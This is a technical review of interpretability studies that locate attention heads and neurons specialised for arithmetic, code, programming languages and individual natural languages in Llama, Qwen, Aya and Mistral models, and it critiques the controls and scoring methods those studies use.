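*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that score how important each part of a model is. It tests how well those scores predict the effect of interventions. The benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring connections, replaces the others with values from a contrasting input, and measures how far the model's behaviour moves from normal. A perfect method gets 0, and randomly chosen connections got about 0.75. For arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, information flow routes got 0.22, while the best gradient-based methods came close to 0. For the name task in the same model, information flow routes got 0.83, worse than random. The benchmark scores connections between components and doesn't cover code or languages other than English, so it tests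 the Llama 2 results only indirectly. It suggests that the arithmetic results deserve more trust than the rest.

### Different heads for different kinds of text

Ferrando and Voita averaged the importance of every head and feed-forward network in Llama 2-7B over 1,000 sentences from each of several sources:

- C4, a collection of mostly English web text
- FLORES-200, in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish
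- CodeParrot, a collection of program code from GitHub
- addition and subtraction problems

They scored each source separately. FLORES contains the same sentences translated into each language, so a difference between a head's English and Russian scores can't come from subject matter.

The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on C4, so pruning the model by these scores would remove some of the main arithmetic heads first. Different heads were important for addition, for code and for non-English text. Addition and subtraction mostly shared their heads, although several were active for only one of the two. The last feed-forward network mattered much less for non-English text than for the other sources, and in some layers the importance of the feed-forward networks for arithmetic fell to zero.

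For the specialised sources, the published plot shows only heads with an average importance above 0.015. If the 32 heads and the running vector contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.030, about twice the threshold. The plot would omit a Russian head with an average of 0.014, as well as a head that matters a great deal for a few Russian words and not at all for the others.

Tokenization could also make a head look specialised for non-English text. Ferrando and Voita found heads in the lower layers that are active only on the later pieces of a word, where they gather information from the earlier pieces. Such a head will seem to matter more in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces than English words. If it scored 0.03 on later pieces and zero elsewhere, and later pieces made up 20% of English tokens and 60% of Russian ones, its average would be 0.006 in English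 and 0.018 in Russian. It would then appear in the plot for Russian only, although it does the same job in both languages. Scoring first and later pieces separately in each language would rule this out.

### Why they found no heads for a single language

Ferrando and Voita suggest that Llama 2 probably had too little training text in each language to develop heads specific to that language. The published language shares fit this explanation. *MEXA* (2024) reports that the training text is 89.70% English and 8.38% "unknown", which includes some of the program code. All the other identified languages together make up the remaining 1.92%. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts Russian at 0.13%. A head that helps with every language other than English is therefore useful on about 15 times as much training text as one that helps only with Russian.

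The threshold and the small number of languages are other possible reasons. Italian and Spanish are closely related and may well share heads, so only Russian had a good chance of standing out. The method was precise enough to separate addition from subtraction, but arithmetic problems follow a few fixed templates, so their averages are less noisy than those for ordinary sentences.

Running the same analysis on a model trained on more non-English text would test this explanation. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) gives the training mix of Llama 3.1 as 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, though these categories differ from those for Llama 2. If the explanation is right, the analysis should find more language-specific heads in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 2. Liu and colleagues found heads tied to single languages in newer multilingual models, but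 they used their gradient score, so the difference could come from the method.

### What the specialised heads write

A head's score shows when it is active, but not what information it adds. To find out, Ferrando and Voita analysed the matrix that turns the vector at an attended position into the head's output, called the output matrix or W. Singular value decomposition splits it into a list of simple operations, with the strongest first:

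x·W = σ₁(x·u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x·u₂)v₂ + …

Each operation adds the vector vᵢ to the output, scaled by the strength σᵢ and by how well the input x matches a pattern uᵢ. Multiplying vᵢ by the matrix that produces the model's logits gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show roughly which words the operation makes more likely.

| Head | Operation | Some of the top ten tokens |
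|---|---|---|
| Code: layer 19, head 17 | 4th | return, Returns, returning, 返 |
| | 6th | function, {}, junit, API |
| Code: layer 17, head 25 | 1st | userId, filename, className |
| | 2nd | iOS, Xcode, iPhone |
| | 3rd | java, JVM, Servlet |
| | 6th | android, Android, apk |
| Non-English: layer 23, head 6 | 1st | ры, 号, と |
| | 2nd | immagini, tout, pour |
| Non-English: layer 13, head 17 | 2nd | Indones, Philipp, Malays, £ |
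| | 3rd | Queensland, Sydney, Australian |

The code heads fit their label well, although head 25 in layer 17 also covers technology companies and products. It has separate operations for Java and Android, which raises the question of whether heads specialise by programming language. Researchers have studied this question in models trained on code.

Head 6 in layer 23 also fits, as its first operation favours pieces of Russian, Chinese and Japanese, while its second favours French and Italian. So a single head can serve many languages and still treat them differently. This may be why a single score per head showed only a non-English group, much as Kim and colleagues suspected when they proposed looking at units smaller than a head.

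Head 17 in layer 13 is a weaker case. Many of its top tokens are English names for places far from the United States, so it could be a geography head. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes an earlier study that used the same decomposition on another set of heads and found them closely tied to geography. The English FLORES sentences contain the same place names, so place names alone shouldn't make the head more active on the translations. But the published results don't include a separate score for this head on the English sentences.

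These lists are weaker evidence than they look, for three reasons. Each head has many operations, and the table shows only two to four of them, sometimes skipping the strongest. The decomposition also doesn't fix the sign of uᵢ and vᵢ, so the same operation may make its top tokens less likely on some inputs. And the output of a head in layer 13 passes through many more layers before it becomes a prediction. Applying the method to heads that are active on all text would show how often they also have such neat topics.

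Intervening on heads gives more direct support for the idea of topic heads. *Head Pursuit* (2025) selected heads for narrow topics, such as colours or numbers, in language models and in models that also handle images. Reversing the sign of these heads' outputs specifically reduced performance on related tasks, and strengthening the outputs made the models produce more content on the topic.

### Removing code and mathematics heads from newer models

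Ferrando and Voita did not remove any of the heads they identified in Llama 2. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed heads for code and mathematics from six newer models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

To find the heads, they avoided switching off each one separately. For code in Llama 3.1 8B, they ran 200 tests, each with a different set of about ten heads switched off, and measured accuracy on 100 short Python problems each time. They then fitted a regression:

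accuracy in a test = baseline + sum of the effects of the heads that were off + error

Removing each head separately would have taken 1,024 tests. The regression includes a penalty that sets most effects to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter for a given task. It also assumes that the effects add up, so it can miss heads that compensate for one another. The researchers removed the five heads with the most negative effects and tested the model on the full set of MBPP problems.

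The last column shows the average change on four English multiple-choice or yes/no tests of common sense and knowledge.

| Model | Code accuracy, all heads | Code accuracy, five heads off | Change on English tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4% | 46.7% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 35.8% | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 25.3% | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36.0% | 0.0% | −2.2 |
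| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 2.7% | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.6% | 4.6% | −1.8 |

The Qwen models lost almost all their ability to solve these problems, but their scores on the English tests fell by less than four points. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the selected heads lowered code accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 1.2 for five random heads. Removing five mathematics heads lowered accuracy on school-level word problems by 23 to 61 points, depending on the model, and lowered scores on the English tests by at most 1.3 points.

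However, the English tests only require choosing between given answers, whereas a code problem requires writing a long piece of text without mistakes. A head that keeps long answers coherent would therefore look like a code head in this comparison. Bair and colleagues found such heads, which they call universal heads and exclude from the lists of code and mathematics heads. When they removed one in Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered every MBPP problem with the same function, a test for prime numbers. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing head 27 in layer 0 lowered average accuracy by 44.5 points on code and 19.7 on mathematics, but by only 1.9 on the English tests. Even if this head is not specific to code, someone relying on those English tests would have judged it nearly useless. A test with long English answers would show how much of the damage is specific to code.

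It is also uncertain which heads are the code heads. Bair and colleagues tried four search procedures on Llama 3.1 8B and listed the top five code heads from each. Only head 31 in layer 24 appears in all four lists. For mathematics, all four procedures found the same two heads, in layers 15 and 16. Removing these two lowered accuracy on the word problems by 35 points. Earlier work had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

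Other work on Llama 3.1 8B also suggests that some parts specialise in arithmetic, but not always in the same layers. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that only a few heads were important for each of eight reasoning functions, and that the mathematics heads were mostly in the higher layers. The two heads that Bair and colleagues found are in the middle of the network. The results may differ because the two studies define mathematics differently. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained smaller units to reproduce what the attention layers do, and some of these units were active specifically on simple sums.

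*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used a different measure, an estimate of how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in a head's weights. The small model it studied had two induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. The two heads had almost the same score on the model's general training text, but one scored much higher than the other on code.

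Bair and colleagues ran these removal experiments only on English prompts and code, so the evidence for the non-English heads in Llama 2 still comes from activity scores and token lists. A small experiment could test these heads directly by switching off head 6 in layer 23 and head 17 in layer 13, separately and together, and measuring the change in loss on the same FLORES sentences in all four languages. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers would serve as a control. If the loss rose in Russian, Italian and Spanish but not in English, this would confirm that the heads serve non-English text as a group.

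## Code-trained models: do heads specialise by programming language?

One of the code heads in Llama 2 had separate operations for Java and for Android, so heads might specialise by programming language as well as by domain. Studies of attention patterns mostly suggest the opposite, with the same heads active in Java and in C or C++, but these studies show only where heads attend. When researchers removed neurons, they found small parts of code models that matter a lot for one programming language and little for some others. Studies that switch off whole heads to compare the effects across programming languages began to appear in 2026.

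### The syntax tree of a three-line program

Programming languages have strict grammars, so software can sort the tokens of any valid program into a tree, called the abstract syntax tree. Take this Python program:

```
if x > 0:
    y = x
    print(y)
```

In slightly simplified form, its tree looks like this:

```
if statement
  if
  comparison:   x  >  0
  :
  block
    assignment:   y  =  x
    call
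      print
      arguments:   (  y  )
```

Every token is attached to a node, called its parent. The tokens x, > and 0 in the first line share a parent because together they form a comparison. The word "if" and the colon also share a parent, although three tokens are between them.

In Java, the same program has a similar tree, with extra brackets around the condition and braces around the block. A head that links opening and closing brackets would therefore have more pairs to link in Java than in Python, and it could look specific to Java even if it did the same job in both languages.

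### Heads that follow the syntax tree

Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, compared attention with syntax trees in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Both are encoders with 144 heads, like BERT, and both learned from code in six programming languages. Wan and colleagues analysed Python, Java and PHP, using 5,000 snippets sampled from the training data. For each head, they looked only at attention weights above 0.3 and computed

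agreement = number of these weights that link tokens with the same parent / number of all these weights

The analysis excluded attention to the special markers and did not count adjacent tokens as a match. In the Python example, the four matching pairs would be x and 0, "if" and the colon, y and x in the second line, and the two brackets.

The best head in CodeBERT, head 1 in layer 11, reached 67.25% agreement. The best head in GraphCodeBERT, head 9 in layer 12, reached 59%. In both models, the heads with the highest agreement were in the deeper layers.

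These figures need a baseline, which Wan and colleagues don't give. In the example, 4 of the 66 possible pairs of tokens count as matches, or 6%. But a head that always attends to the token two places away would match 3 times out of 10 without any knowledge of grammar. To identify such heads, Wan and colleagues measured how much each head's attention changes with the content of the code:

variability = Σ |α − ᾱ| / (2 · Σ α)

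Here α is the attention weight between two positions in one snippet, and ᾱ is the average weight between the same positions over all snippets. A head whose weights depend only on position scores 0. The best CodeBERT head's weights depended on content, so attention to a fixed distance doesn't explain its agreement with the tree. But the measure covers only the first ten tokens of each snippet, which in a function are mostly its name and arguments.

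The 0.3 threshold also hides some heads. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3, and a head that spreads its attention more widely may never pass the threshold. Wan and colleagues left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above 0.3.

They plotted each head's agreement separately for the three languages but did not compare the plots head by head. They don't say which language the 67.25% comes from. The study therefore shows that some heads follow the syntax tree, but not whether the same heads do so in Python, Java and PHP. Correlating the three sets of scores would answer this without running the model again.

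### Heads that follow control and data

A syntax tree leaves out much of what a program does. In the example, the condition in line 1 decides whether lines 2 and 3 run, which is a control dependency. Line 3 prints the value that line 2 stored in y, which is a data dependency. The order in which the lines run is the control flow.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, looked for heads that follow these three relations in seven code models, including CodeBERT and two large text-generating models, StarCoder and CodeLlama-7B. For each token in a program, they split the remaining tokens into related and unrelated ones and compared the attention a head gave to the two groups. They called a head semantic if it gave significantly more attention to the related tokens. They did this on a dataset of Java programs (Java250) and one of C and C++ programs (POJ-104).

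They found a large overlap between the semantic heads for the two datasets and concluded that models share some attention patterns across programming languages. But the overlap is bound to be large when nearly every head qualifies. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected by chance, which is the share of all heads that qualify in C/C++.

| Model and relation | Semantic heads, Java | Semantic heads, C/C++ | Java heads that also qualify in C/C++ | Expected by chance |
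|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, control dependency | 65 | 93 | 96.9% | 64.6% |
| CodeBERT, data dependency | 133 | 115 | 85.7% | 79.9% |
| StarCoder, control flow | 1,372 | 1,844 | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| StarCoder, data dependency | 1,253 | 1,892 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, control flow | 423 | 830 | 96.0% | 81.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B, data dependency | 100 | 977 | 81.0% | 95.4% |

(The paper gives CodeLlama 960 heads, which can't be right if 977 of them qualify. The calculation uses 1,024, the number in Llama 2-7B, from which Meta developed CodeLlama.)

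CodeBERT's heads for control dependency overlap much more than chance would predict. In StarCoder, the overlap for data dependency is what chance would produce, because 1,892 of its 1,920 heads qualify in C/C++, too many for the test to identify specialised heads.

CodeLlama's overlap for data dependency is lower than chance. Only 47 of its heads fail to qualify in C/C++, but they include 19 of the 100 Java heads, compared with about five expected by chance. Ma, Liu and colleagues treat the 81% overlap as evidence of sharing, but an overlap below chance suggests that some heads follow data dependencies in Java and not in C or C++. This evidence is weak because they tested the large models on only 100 inputs, and the two datasets contain different programs, so differences in length or coding style could produce the same result.

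Java, C and C++ also have similar syntax, so heads that serve all three may not work the same way in Python, which marks blocks with indentation.

### Why attention is weaker evidence than removal

A head can attend to a related token without the model's prediction depending on that head, because the head's output may be tiny, unused by later layers or duplicated by another head. *Naturalness of Attention* (2023) accounts for output size by measuring CodeBERT's attention on Java and Python both as raw weights and as the length of the weighted vectors. These measurements don't show whether later layers use the vectors.

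A head can also attend to the right tokens and push the model towards the wrong answer. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes a task in which a code model has to finish a line with the right number of closing parentheses. Head 0 in layer 30 favoured the correct token whether the line needed two, three or four. Head 24 in layer 27 favoured it when the line needed two, but worked against it when the line needed three or four. A difference in a head's effect between Python and Java may therefore reflect how deeply the brackets are nested more than the language.

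Research on neurons shows more directly that activity can be a misleading guide to which parts of a model matter for a language. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) first selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by how often they were active in each of five programming languages, then switched off each language's neurons and had the model write programs. Without the 1,693 "Java" neurons, the share of Java problems the model solved in three attempts rose from 49.4% to 51.5%. Without the "Python" neurons, the Python score fell by only 3.6 points, but the JavaScript score fell by 14.9.

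### Neurons that serve one programming language

Yin and colleagues therefore developed another score, which also takes into account how strongly the loss reacts to a neuron:

score(n, language) = average over code samples of |activation of n| · |∂L / ∂activation of n|

They kept neurons whose score in one language was at least 1.5 times the score in any other, and took the top 1% of those. The neurons come from both the attention blocks and the feed-forward networks. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved after they switched off these neurons. The last column shows the percentage for the language in that row when they instead switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

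| Neurons switched off | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript | Same language, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 | |
| 2,290 for C++ | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| 1,008 for Java | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.1 | 37.8 |
| 315 for Go | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 | 32.9 |

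The Go result is the clearest. Switching off 315 of about 1.5 million neurons removed almost all of the model's ability to write Go and hardly affected Java or Python. Switching off 2,290 random neurons lowered C++ performance by 16 points, so the random control is noisy and differences of a few points mean little.

Removing the Python neurons also eliminated most of the model's JavaScript ability, which suggests that these neurons serve both languages. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model trained for code, removing the Python neurons lowered JavaScript only from 98.2% to 97.0%. So whether two languages share neurons depends on the model. Sharing can also be lopsided, as in Llama, where the C++ neurons mattered a lot for Java but the Java neurons mattered little for C++.

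In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected neurons for eleven programming languages and English by activity alone, then measured how much perplexity rose when they switched them off. For most languages in Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons affected that language more than the others. The exceptions included Java and C#, whose internal representations were also the most similar to those of other programming languages. In CodeLlama-7B, only the English neurons clearly affected their own language more than the others. The researchers suspect that CodeLlama shares its code neurons widely because Meta made it by training Llama 2 further, mainly on code, but they didn't test this.

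The two studies partly agree on Java. When Yin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, the Java neurons affected Java much less than the C++, Python and Go neurons affected their own languages, though the JavaScript neurons had a similarly small effect on JavaScript. The studies disagree about whether activity is a good enough guide, perhaps partly because Kargaran and colleagues measured perplexity, which can rise slightly without making a program fail, whereas Yin and colleagues counted working programs.

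Neither result applies directly to attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has more than a thousand neurons for every head, so a head can look general even if its parts specialise. The Java and Android operations in Llama 2's code head suggest that this can happen.

### Pruning weights for one programming language

Pruning experiments show a similar but weaker preference. Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, removed half the weights of CodeLlama-13B with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. They made one pruned version for each of four languages, estimating the inputs from 128 samples of code in that language. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved within ten attempts.

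| Calibration language | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | 61.0 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

Each pruned model was the best of the four in the language used to calibrate it. If the calibration language made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 256 experiments. The advantage was mostly 3 to 6 points, although the model calibrated on Python was less than a point behind the JavaScript one in JavaScript. In a separate test on four models, calibrating with English web text never gave the best result for code. The method prunes single weights throughout the model, so these results don't show how much of the preference comes from attention heads.

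### Switching off heads by programming language

Bair and colleagues removed whole heads but tested only on Python problems. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) tests heads and feed-forward blocks separately for Rust, C# and PHP, in five models from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families. The method replaces the output of each head or block with its average, and keeps the 12 or 40 parts whose replacement most weakens the effect under study on prompts in the target language. It then uses patching to measure how far each part shifts the model's output, and adds parts one at a time until they produce 90% of the full set's effect. The resulting group, or circuit, counts as specific if it also shifts the output towards the target language.

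The study is subtitled "Budget and Probe Decide What Looks Localised", where the budget is the number of parts kept. A shortlist of 12 limits the circuit to 12 parts. If 30 heads each did a little of the work for Rust, the method could still produce a compact Rust circuit, and a budget of 40 might give a very different result. Ranking parts on Rust prompts alone also can't separate Rust heads from general ones.

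Some heads in code models carry information that isn't tied to a programming language. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identifies 122 such heads in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In one example, the first prompt asks for a palindrome check in C++ and the second asks for a check for duplicate characters in Python. The method copies the outputs of selected heads from the first prompt into the second and adjusts the selection until the model writes a palindrome check in Python. These heads carry what the program should do, while the second prompt still determines the language. But the search rewarded this behaviour, so it would not have found heads that serve a single language.

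One could look for heads that specialise by programming language by taking the same problems solved in several languages, switching off each head in turn, and recording how much the loss on each solution rises. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing five languages would take 5,120 runs, each over one language's solutions with one head off. The loss should be summed over each program, as it is over each sentence for translated text. Half of the problems would be used to select heads and the other half to test them, with random heads from the same layers as a control. Including Java and C# alongside Python would show whether a head serves one language or a family with similar syntax, and scoring brackets separately would identify heads that only match brackets.

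The neuron studies and the head study all use popular programming languages, so such an experiment should also include a rarely used one like Fortran. A model with little Fortran in its training data may handle it entirely with general code heads, as Llama 2 seems to do for individual natural languages. The model should also write complete programs with the selected heads switched off, because a small rise in loss doesn't show whether the code still runs.

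## Aya, Llama 3.2 and Mistral: heads tied to single languages

Ferrando and Voita found heads in Llama 2 that served non-English text in general, but none that served a single language. Liu and colleagues report finding single-language heads in all three newer models they examined. Switching off about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Aya-23-8B raised perplexity on Chinese by 63%, compared with 3% for random heads. These heads clearly matter for their languages, but the evidence that each group serves only its own language is weaker, and it is still unclear whether the heads respond to the language or to its script.

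### From the gradient score to LAHIS

Liu and colleagues call their score LAHIS, for Language Attention Head Importance Scores. It changes the gradient score in one way. The linear estimate of the rise in loss without a head is −∂L/∂g, so LAHIS counts a text x only if the derivative on it is negative:

LAHIS(h) = average over x of |g · ∂L(x)/∂g| · [1 if ∂L(x)/∂g < 0, otherwise 0]

With g at 1, the factor g changes nothing. Averaging over Wikipedia text in one language gives one ranking of the heads per language.

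The accompanying text describes a slightly different calculation, which multiplies the ordinary gradient score by the share of texts with a negative derivative. The two versions can rank heads differently, as an example with two invented heads and four texts shows.

| | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on the four texts | −0.06, +0.02, +0.02, +0.01 | −0.01 on each |
| Gradient score | 0.0275 | 0.010 |
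| LAHIS, printed formula | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| LAHIS, as described in words | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Estimated rise in loss without the head | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

Removing Y should do four times as much damage as removing X, but the printed formula ranks X higher because it ignores the three texts on which X does harm instead of subtracting that harm. LAHIS can therefore give a high score to a head that helps a lot on a few texts and hurts a little on most. Liu and colleagues don't report how well LAHIS scores match the effects of switching off heads one at a time, though they could have checked this on a small sample of text.

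### Removing the top 2% for each language

The researchers scored attention heads for ten languages each in Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and for seven in Mistral-7B, covering 13 languages in total. For each language, they selected the top 2% of heads, excluding language-general ones. This gives about 20 heads in Aya and Mistral and 14 in Llama, or fewer if they removed the general heads after selecting the top 2%, which their description leaves unclear. They then switched off the selected heads and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in the same language.

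In Aya, perplexity on Chinese rose from 8.66 to 14.1, but only to 8.94 when the same number of random heads were turned off. On English, it rose from 8.18 to 9.57, compared with 8.26 for random heads. The table gives the percentage rise for all three models.

| Language | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17% | 20% | 13% |
| Spanish | 56% | | 58% |
| Portuguese | 41% | 36% | |
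| Italian | | 39% | |
| German | | 44% | |
| Indonesian | 40% | 117% | |
| Vietnamese | 39% | 32% | 73% |
| Greek | 21% | 42% | 25% |
| Hindi | 41% | | 40% |
| Thai | | 37% | 77% |
| Chinese | 63% | | |
| Japanese | 25% | 36% | 41% |
| Korean | 33% | 39% | |

Turning off random heads never raised perplexity by more than 4.4%, so LAHIS does find heads that matter. Turning off the top-ranked heads had the smallest effect on English in all three models. This may be because models trained on a lot of English have more heads that can stand in for one another on English text, or because the language-general heads, which stayed on, do much of the processing for English. A researcher who ran this experiment only in English would conclude that the top-ranked heads matter much less than they do in most other languages.

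### The cross-language grid

A rule that takes the top 2% always returns some heads, even for a model in which every head serves all languages. Leaving out the heads that rank high everywhere also makes the lists for different languages look more distinct. To check that the remaining heads are language-specific, Liu and colleagues switched off each language's heads and measured perplexity in every language. Their heatmap has a row for each group of heads and a column for each test language, and the cells on the diagonal, where heads and language match, are the darkest. They conclude that almost every language is affected most by the loss of its own heads.

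This is a weaker result than it sounds. The Spanish heads are the ones that scored highest on Spanish, so removing them should harm Spanish more than removing any other group of the same size. This would be true even if the Spanish and Portuguese heads did nearly the same job, as in these invented figures:

| Heads switched off | Rise in loss, Spanish | Rise in loss, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Top heads for Spanish | 0.45 | 0.42 |
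| Top heads for Portuguese | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Performance in each language drops most when its own heads are removed, but neither group is specific to one language. To show that the Spanish heads are specific, a comparison along a row would have to show that removing them hurts Portuguese and the other languages much less than Spanish. The paper's text gives no numbers for the off-diagonal cells and doesn't identify the exceptions behind "almost".

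Cells in the same row are also hard to compare if they show the raw increase in perplexity, as the caption suggests. A rise of 1.2 is 41% for Hindi in Aya, where perplexity starts at 2.89, but only 11% for Portuguese, where it starts at 11.2. The two cells would have the same shade. Plotting the change in loss would fix this, although differences in tokenization would remain.

### Test text and random heads

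Liu and colleagues don't say whether they measured perplexity on the same Wikipedia text they used to score the heads. If they did, some heads may have made the list only because they happened to suit those articles, and the damage would look too large. As a rough estimate, if the text consists of 600 chunks of 512 tokens and a head's effect on the loss varies between chunks with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average effect has a standard error of about 0.0008. Even if all the heads were equally important, the top 2% would exceed the average by about 2.4 standard errors each, or 0.04 for 20 heads together. In Aya, the measured loss rose by 0.49 for Chinese and 0.16 for English, so reused text could account for a quarter of the English rise but can't explain the Chinese one.

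Differences in subject matter are harder to dismiss. Wikipedia articles in different languages are not translations of each other, and the samples seem to contain different kinds of text. Aya's perplexity was 4.22 on Spanish and 11.2 on Portuguese, a large gap for such similar languages. Llama's perplexity on Indonesian was only 2.98, and Indonesian had the largest relative rise, to 6.47. If the Indonesian sample contained many short articles built from the same template, heads that copy repeated phrases would score high and look like Indonesian heads. Scoring the heads on translations of the same sentences would rule this out.

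The researchers also don't report how many random sets they drew, and the damage from random removal varies with which heads are drawn. About ten of Aya's heads are language-general, so a random set of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, unless the researchers excluded them. In Llama, where they count about 5% of the heads as general, a random set of 14 has about a 50% chance. A single draw can therefore make random removal look much more or less harmful than it is on average.

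Masking attention heads can reduce accuracy more in other languages than in English. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking 50 random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 73.2% to 67.2% in English and from 48.0% to 14.0% in Swahili. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell by 17.2 points in English and only 2.0 in Swahili, but the model had solved only 6.4% of the Swahili problems before masking.

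Random heads should also come from the same layers as the heads under test, because LAHIS mostly selects heads in the lower layers, whereas a random set is spread over the whole model. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) use a stricter design in *Bridge Routing Heads*. They first used LAHIS to narrow the search for heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B that help to answer two-step questions, such as naming the capital of a tennis player's home country. They then replaced the heads' outputs with averages, kept only heads whose replacement made the right answer less likely, and compared the remaining groups with 20 random sets from the same layers. The groups that served all five languages did 39 to 89 times as much damage as the random sets. Liu and colleagues could apply the same controls to their language heads without changing the score.

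### Heads that rank high in every language

To find language-general heads, Liu and colleagues took the top 4% of heads for each language in Aya and the top 19% in Llama, then kept the heads that appeared on all ten lists. This left about 1% of Aya's heads and 5% of Llama's. They don't explain why the cut-offs differ so much. Ten random lists of 19% would have no heads in common, so the overlap is not due to chance.

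They switched these heads off and had the models summarise 500 news articles per language from XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles with reference summaries. They scored the results with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a summary's meaning with the reference's and here runs from 0 to 100. The average fell from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while removing random heads made almost no difference. (The paper's text gives the loss in Llama as 19.2 points, but its table gives 16.7.) Some summaries became repetitive or meaningless.

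The effect varied widely by language. In Aya, the score fell by 20.4 points for Indonesian but by only 1.7 for Hindi, so heads that rank high in Hindi were hardly needed for Hindi summaries. In Llama, it fell by 32.7 points for Vietnamese, 23.1 for Korean, 8.2 for English and 5.2 for Portuguese. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the heads contribute unequally. The Llama figures show that even general heads can look fairly dispensable in English, which is a risk for anyone pruning a model.

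### Replies in the wrong language

Multilingual models sometimes answer in English when the user writes in another language. Mistral often did this on XL-Sum. When the article and instructions were in Vietnamese, only 35% of its summaries were in Vietnamese. Liu and colleagues switched off the heads that ranked highest for English and retested the model on 100 articles per language.

| Language of the article | English heads off, share of all heads | Right language, before | Right language, after | BERTScore, before | BERTScore, after |
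|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5% | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 5% | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 1% | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 1% | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 1% | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

BERTScores probably rose because Mistral switched from English to Vietnamese, since an English summary matches a Vietnamese reference poorly. Removing the ten English heads did no visible harm to summaries in Japanese, where Mistral rarely made the mistake of writing in English. This is better evidence that the heads are specific to English than the diagonal of the grid, because it shows that the model can lose them and still work in another language.

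The experiment would be more convincing with a control. Liu and colleagues don't report what happens when they switch off the same number of random heads, or the top heads for another language, nor how well Mistral still summarises English articles. They also used five times as many heads for Spanish and Vietnamese as for the other languages without explaining how they chose those numbers. If they tried several values on the same 100 articles and kept the best, the 100% scores are somewhat too optimistic. Even without such tuning, a true rate of about 96% could produce 100 correct out of 100.

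They also tested whether adjusting these heads changes which text a model relies on. Each prompt gave two conflicting statements about Alice, for example that she is a scientist (in Chinese) and a teacher (in Hindi), and then asked for her occupation in English. The models tended to follow the second statement, perhaps because it was closer to the question. The researchers either strengthened the heads for the language of the first statement or switched off those for the second. The share of answers following the first statement rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share following the second fell by about 12. They tried gate values of 0, 2, 3 and 5 and reported the one with the strongest effect, so the typical effect is smaller.

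### Training 14 to 20 gate values

Switching heads off is crude, so Liu and colleagues also tried to find better gate values through training. They trained only the gates of the top 2% of heads for a language, making two passes over 200 questions from XQuAD, a multilingual set of questions about short passages. Training took 30 seconds. They then tested the model on 800 other questions.

| Model | Unchanged | 14–20 random gates trained | 14–20 language gates trained |
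|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 55.3% | 56.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

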